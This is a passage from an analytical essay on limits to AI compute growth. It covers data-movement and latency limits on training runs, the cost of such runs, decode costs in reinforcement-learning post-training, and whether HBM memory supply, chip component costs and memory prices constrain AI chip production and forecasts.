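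A developer can also enlarge the batch during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical batch size rises as training proceeds, so a batch that would be wasteful at the start can be efficient later. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) presents a scaling law that treats the number of updates and the batch size as separate inputs. Fitting this law takes far fewer training runs, because runs with a poorly chosen batch size also provide useful data.

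Together, these studies suggest that a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is too low for H100s and that one nearer 3 × 10³⁰ is more plausible. But this relies on a very long extrapolation, because *Power Lines* reports that the formula from Zhang and colleagues came from a model with 302 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than the one Epoch AI describes at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Groups of chips can also combine their results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group makes many updates on its own before it exchanges results with the others. Its developers tested up to 500 updates between exchanges and found only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. DiLoCo reduces the network bandwidth needed between groups but not the HBM bandwidth needed within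 them.

### Tokens, depth and run length

Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), or over 200 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version. A higher ratio of tokens to parameters makes data movement harder because the model has smaller matrices and needs more updates. With the same batch size and number of layers, ten times as many tokens per parameter lowers the latency limit tenfold. Larger datasets allow larger batches, which would recover part of the loss.

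The evidence on depth is thin. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from the models in the Chinchilla study that the number of layers grows with N to the power 0.27, which nearly cancels the growth they assumed in batch size. The Chinchilla study did not test whether that rate of growth was the best choice. If wider models with fewer layers performed as well, the limits would be much higher.

The bandwidth and latency limits both grow with the square of training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one. On H100s, this would raise the baseline from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved hardware and algorithms.

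### Will money run out first?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP training run would cost over a trillion dollars at the late-2024 price of $3.50 per H100-hour. That assumes nearly perfect utilisation. At a more realistic 40%, the run would cost about $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 35% a year, which would reduce the $2.5 trillion to about $400 billion by 2030.

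A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost much less, about $50 billion in 2024 prices and perhaps $15 billion by 2028. So if batches grow as slowly as in the baseline, data movement will slow training while developers can still afford larger runs. Developers will probably run out of money first if batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found.

### How close are today's largest runs?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, the 400-fold increase needed to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take closer to four years.

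Growth has stayed roughly on that path. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Parekh reports a newer New York Times estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about a twentieth of the H100 limit, which training runs would reach in the second half of 2028 if their compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

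OpenAI used newer hardware than the simulations did. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, the company trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, and 400,000 GPUs are due to come online next. At 8 bits and 30% utilisation, 400,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs could do almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a quarter of the H100 limit.

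The racks should also raise the limit itself, because they extend the fastest links from eight GPUs to 72. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated a cluster with such links throughout, the limit was 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so for chips like the H100, larger racks would raise it less than 20-fold. Blackwell's HBM bandwidth has nearly kept pace with its arithmetic speed, but if the links between racks haven't, the gain will be smaller.

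Data movement therefore looks unlikely to slow a conventional run on current hardware in 2028. Developers may also put less of their compute into such runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to a shift towards post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

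### Reinforcement learning brings back the limits of decode

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is decode, so it is usually memory-bound even though it happens during training.

Generation takes two operations per parameter and the updates take six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a larger share of the time because it runs at lower utilisation. If the updates run at 40% utilisation and generation at 17%, Erdil's estimate for decode on H100s, generation takes about 44% of the GPU-hours. At 3% utilisation, as in the earlier example with 128,000-token contexts, it takes over 80%. Epoch AI also concludes that generation takes more GPU-hours than the backward pass, the part of the update that works out how to change the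 weights.

Memory capacity also matters at this stage, because the KV caches of unfinished attempts limit how many a chip can write at once. The abundant capacity that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe in conventional training doesn't carry over.

Long attempts also create a new version of the latency limit. An H100 that generates 48 tokens per second for each user, as in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, needs about 35 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, and faster memory would directly shorten that time. If every update had to wait for attempts of that length, a three-month run could complete fewer than 4,000 updates.

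Developers avoid much of the waiting with asynchronous training, which uses attempts from a version of the model that is often two to five updates old. The chips must then process each attempt again with the current weights, which adds arithmetic. Developers can also generate attempts far from the chips that update the model. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect combined attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines over the internet, and discarded sets of attempts from which the model could learn nothing. Generating attempts used four times as much compute as the updates did. This kind of training relies less on the network than conventional training does, but much more on each chip's HBM.

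## Is memory now the input that limits growth in AI compute?

Memory can limit how many AI chips exist as well as how fast each one runs. A chipmaker can't finish a chip without HBM, so a shortage would hold back total compute even if every completed chip ran at full speed. People who call memory the bottleneck may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip. Estimates of what each part costs can settle this.
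- The supply of HBM caps the number of chips. For this to be true, HBM has to be the binding input, the one whose shortage sets total output. Chipmakers could then turn extra HBM into extra chips, but would gain little from more of anything else.
- Growth in FLOP/$ is a misleading guide to growth in useful compute. Testing this means comparing FLOP/$ with the memory, or the finished work, that the same dollar buys.

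None of these implies the others. An expensive part can be plentiful, and a shortage of a cheap one can stop a production line.

### How much of a chip's cost is memory?

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts in chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied the cost per chip by estimated production in each quarter.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
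|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging, which joins memory to processor | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies (the processors) | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share was 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025. If memory's cost is at one end of its range and the cost of every other part is at the opposite end, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. The wider ranges overlap, so the rise in memory's share is less certain than its rank as the largest item, which holds even at 42%.

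Total spending on these parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM spending rose 2.7-fold, from about $12 billion to $32 billion. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing capacity also grew 2.7-fold, so memory spending per unit of new capacity stayed about the same, while total spending on the other parts only doubled. One reason is that chips now carry more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200.

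The purchase price of an AI chip includes the designer's other costs and profit as well as the cost of components. Sales data from Epoch AI imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so HBM made up roughly a sixth of the price. This share is approximate because the sales include Chinese chips and chipmakers buy memory months before they sell the finished product.

When memory prices rise, how much more buyers pay depends on how designers set their own prices. With HBM at 63% of component cost, a 50% rise in HBM prices adds about 32% to that cost. Buyers pay about 8% more if designers pass on only the extra dollars, and about 32% more if designers keep the same percentage margin.

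### How the bottleneck moved from packaging to HBM

In late 2024 the scarcest input was advanced packaging. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount processors and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and the four big chip designers were taking nearly all of its CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates used by Epoch AI. HBM became scarcer as packaging capacity grew, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies consumed nearly all of the HBM supply.

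Over all of 2025, they took more than 90% of both HBM (by value) and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Epoch AI infers that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks. A designer can get more logic wafers by outbidding a phone company, but HBM has few other buyers to outbid.

The four companies' large share of HBM is weaker evidence of a memory shortage than it looks. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, so they would take most of it even if it were plentiful. Export controls also raised the four companies' share by shutting out Chinese customers, to whom Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

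Order books are better evidence of whether memory is the limit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all HBM, had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, calls HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on chip production as of late 2025.

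The most direct evidence is that designers are considering chips with less memory. According to a Korean news report, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects designers to look first at stacks with eight layers of DRAM instead of 12. The same amount of DRAM would then fill 50% more stacks, but each gigabyte would cost 10–20% more because every stack needs its own base die.

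A second Korean report, *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026), says the investment bank Cantor heard at an August trade show that NVIDIA was favouring eight-layer stacks to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs. This is second-hand, and TrendForce also mentions saving money as a motive. But if NVIDIA is accepting a higher price per gigabyte to make more chips, that suggests it is short of HBM.

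The change also shows that the cap is flexible. Removing layers cuts a stack's capacity by a third but needn't reduce its bandwidth, which depends on the width and speed of its connections. Designers can therefore ship more FLOP/s with the same amount of HBM, though each stack has less room for weights and KV caches.

### Why is it hard to make more HBM?

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers and uses three to four times as many per bit, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. This is partly because each HBM layer needs space for vertical connections that carry power and data through the chip. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, compare two SK Hynix products and find that the ordinary DRAM fits 85% more bits into each square millimetre. Lower yields probably explain much of the remaining difference. If 99%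 of the bonds between layers succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 89% of 12-layer ones.

Memory makers can convert DRAM lines to HBM by adding equipment for the vertical connections. Adding this equipment was the main bottleneck in 2025, but memory makers now have less reason to convert. At the 2026 average price of about $13 per GB, HBM earns no more per wafer than ordinary DRAM would at $3.30 to $4.50 per GB, even before subtracting the cost of stacking. As DRAM prices surged, Korean media reported that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion to HBM4, the newest generation, and moving capacity back to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) describes how memory makers can also use the higher DRAM prices to demand more for HBM4.

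| HBM price | Per GB |
|---|---|
| Average in 2026, TrendForce | $13 |
| Average in 2027, TrendForce forecast | $30 |
| HBM4 in 2027, TrendForce forecast | $24–44 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for NVIDIA, Cantor | $32 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for Broadcom, Cantor | $36 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for AMD, Cantor | $40 |

Part of the rise in the average comes from the shift to HBM4, which TrendForce expects to make up about half of shipments in 2027. Cantor's figures come from conversations at the trade show, where people also said makers had already sold all their 2027 HBM.

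Data centres have limited room to take more DRAM from other industries. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts their share of world memory output at about 70% in 2026. It also cites reports that OpenAI secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of global output. Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that long-term contracts cover a growing share of capacity.

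New factories will help, but slowly. CSIS estimates that each costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start production. TrendForce expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive said 2027 would be the worst year of the wider memory shortage (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026), and the company still predicted in October that shortages would last until at least 2030 (ServerNews, *SK Hynix*, 2026). SK Hynix can negotiate higher prices if buyers believe this, so TrendForce's shorter horizon is a safer basis for a forecast.

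### Is memory growing more slowly than arithmetic?

Published growth rates can give the wrong answer if they measure different things.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 4.1× | Since 2022 | Running total |
| Computing capacity | 3.3× | Since 2022 | Running total |
| Computing capacity | 2.5× | Since 2024 | New chips each quarter |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023–2025 | New chips each quarter |

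Epoch AI's 4.1 figure for memory bandwidth covers all chips shipped since 2022, while the 2.5 covers quarterly additions, so comparing the two doesn't show that bandwidth is growing much faster. The 4.1 also includes the surge of 2023, when Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. If shipments continue to grow more slowly than they did in 2023, growth in the running totals will slow too.

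The fair comparison, between the running totals of bandwidth and computing capacity, implies that bandwidth per unit of computing capacity rose by about 24% a year. The ratio rises across Epoch AI's whole uncertainty range for bandwidth growth, 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. But HBM supply could still limit growth, because a shortage could reduce the number of chips without changing the bandwidth of each one.

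### Does FLOP/$ mislead?

Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation replaced older GPUs. Any effect of the memory shortage on purchase prices was therefore smaller than the gain from better chips.

The measure itself favours arithmetic, however. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so faster 4-bit arithmetic raises the score even for buyers who don't use it. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The same data imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, which gives:

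| Per dollar | GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's performance measure | 2.3× |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 1.6× |
| Memory capacity | 2.2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5× |

For decode limited by bandwidth, the headline figure overstates the improvement by more than half. The improvement is even smaller relative to the H200, which made up most sales of that generation by 2025. If the H200 cost the same $26,000, the GB300 provided almost no more bandwidth per dollar.

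The FLOP/$ trend can also be too pessimistic, since the capacity to serve agents has grown faster than 8-bit computing capacity. So it is a poor guide to the cost of any particular kind of work.

The 49% trend ends in 2025, before the largest increases in memory prices, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. If memory still makes up 63% of component cost, the 122% rise in memory prices that TrendForce forecasts would add about 77% to that cost. If chip designers passed on only the extra dollars, chip prices would rise by about 20%, canceling five or six months of progress at the 49% rate. If they kept their percentage margins, the increase would cancel about 17 months. Forecasts of FLOP/$ for 2027 therefore depend heavily on how much of the added cost NVIDIA and its competitors absorb.

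### How do compute forecasts treat memory?

In its 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI included HBM as a limit on chip production. It expected HBM and packaging capacity to let GPU output grow by 30–100% a year, enough in the median case to devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million, largely because of uncertainty about HBM and packaging.

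This approach needs an assumption about how much memory each unit of compute will use. An H100 has 80 GB, while a GB300 has about 114 GB per H100-equivalent of 8-bit compute. At the newer ratio, 100 million H100-equivalents would need 11.4 billion GB of HBM instead of 8 billion. A forecaster who assumed that compute would grow in step with HBM output would overestimate compute by about 40% between those two generations.

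*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has a similar structure. Dean assumes that HBM and packaging capacity each double every year, then lowers the growth rate to 1.65-fold a year because newer products are harder to make. Chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year in the forecast. Dean measures that stock by arithmetic performance, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

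Dean projected that the compute in newly produced chips would grow 2.2-fold in 2025 and the total stock 2.1-fold, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that new capacity grew 2.7-fold and the stock threefold. The definitions differ slightly, but Dean's forecast, which was built around HBM and packaging limits, was too low in the year that HBM became the main bottleneck. The supply of an input that limits growth can still increase quickly, and by more than forecasters expect.

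In its 2026 analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI treats memory as a limit on performance. It projects that memory bandwidth will keep growing faster than arithmetic capacity, and argues that whichever grows more slowly will limit performance in the long run. By that argument, memory matters mainly in the short term and for long contexts, and arithmetic is the later limit. But both growth rates come from past shipments. If HBM shortages reduce the number of chips, they will slow both trends at once, and comparing the trends won't show that memory was the cause.

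Dean comes closest to combining the two roles of memory, but does not forecast HBM prices separately. A fuller model would project HBM production, set how much goes into each chip, and calculate how those chips perform on a given mix of work.

### What could relieve the shortage, or bind first?

Memory may continue to limit growth in AI compute because demand is rising quickly and factories are slow to add supply. Epoch AI's rough proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. In a January 2026 blog post on the coming compute crunch, Alderson adds that the memory shortage most affects agents, the use with the fastest-growing demand, because they depend on cached context.

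Some chips avoid HBM. Cerebras makes a very large chip with 44 GB of memory on the processor itself and, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, about 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth. But 44 GB is too little for the largest models. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes up 500 GB, so the weights alone would need 12 of these chips. Such designs can replace HBM-based chips for work that needs very fast answers, but they are poorly suited to long contexts that need a lot of memory.

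Reducing the memory that models need has more potential, since developers can shrink both weights and KV caches without waiting for new factories. Patel and colleagues doubt that the savings last, arguing that developers use extra memory to build larger models with longer contexts until it runs out again. Their examples concern new hardware, but software savings could have the same effect. HBM would then stay scarce, but each gigabyte would still support more work, which matters more than scarcity for a forecast of AI output.

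Other inputs could become scarcer than HBM. Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced logic to tighten as NVIDIA's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In a 2024 study, it expected power to limit training first and chip manufacturing second. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2024 and again in 2025. Power therefore doesn't seem to have stopped the largest buyers, though these figures are weak evidence about smaller ones.

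Money may be the strongest alternative to memory as the limiting input. If new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, spending must be growing by about 68% a year. CSIS's spending figures for four large technology companies, $217 billion in 2024 and a projected $650 billion in 2026, imply a similar rate of 73% a year. If spending levelled off, growth in new capacity would fall to about 49% a year even with unlimited HBM. Higher memory prices would cause money to limit growth sooner, because each dollar would buy fewer chips.
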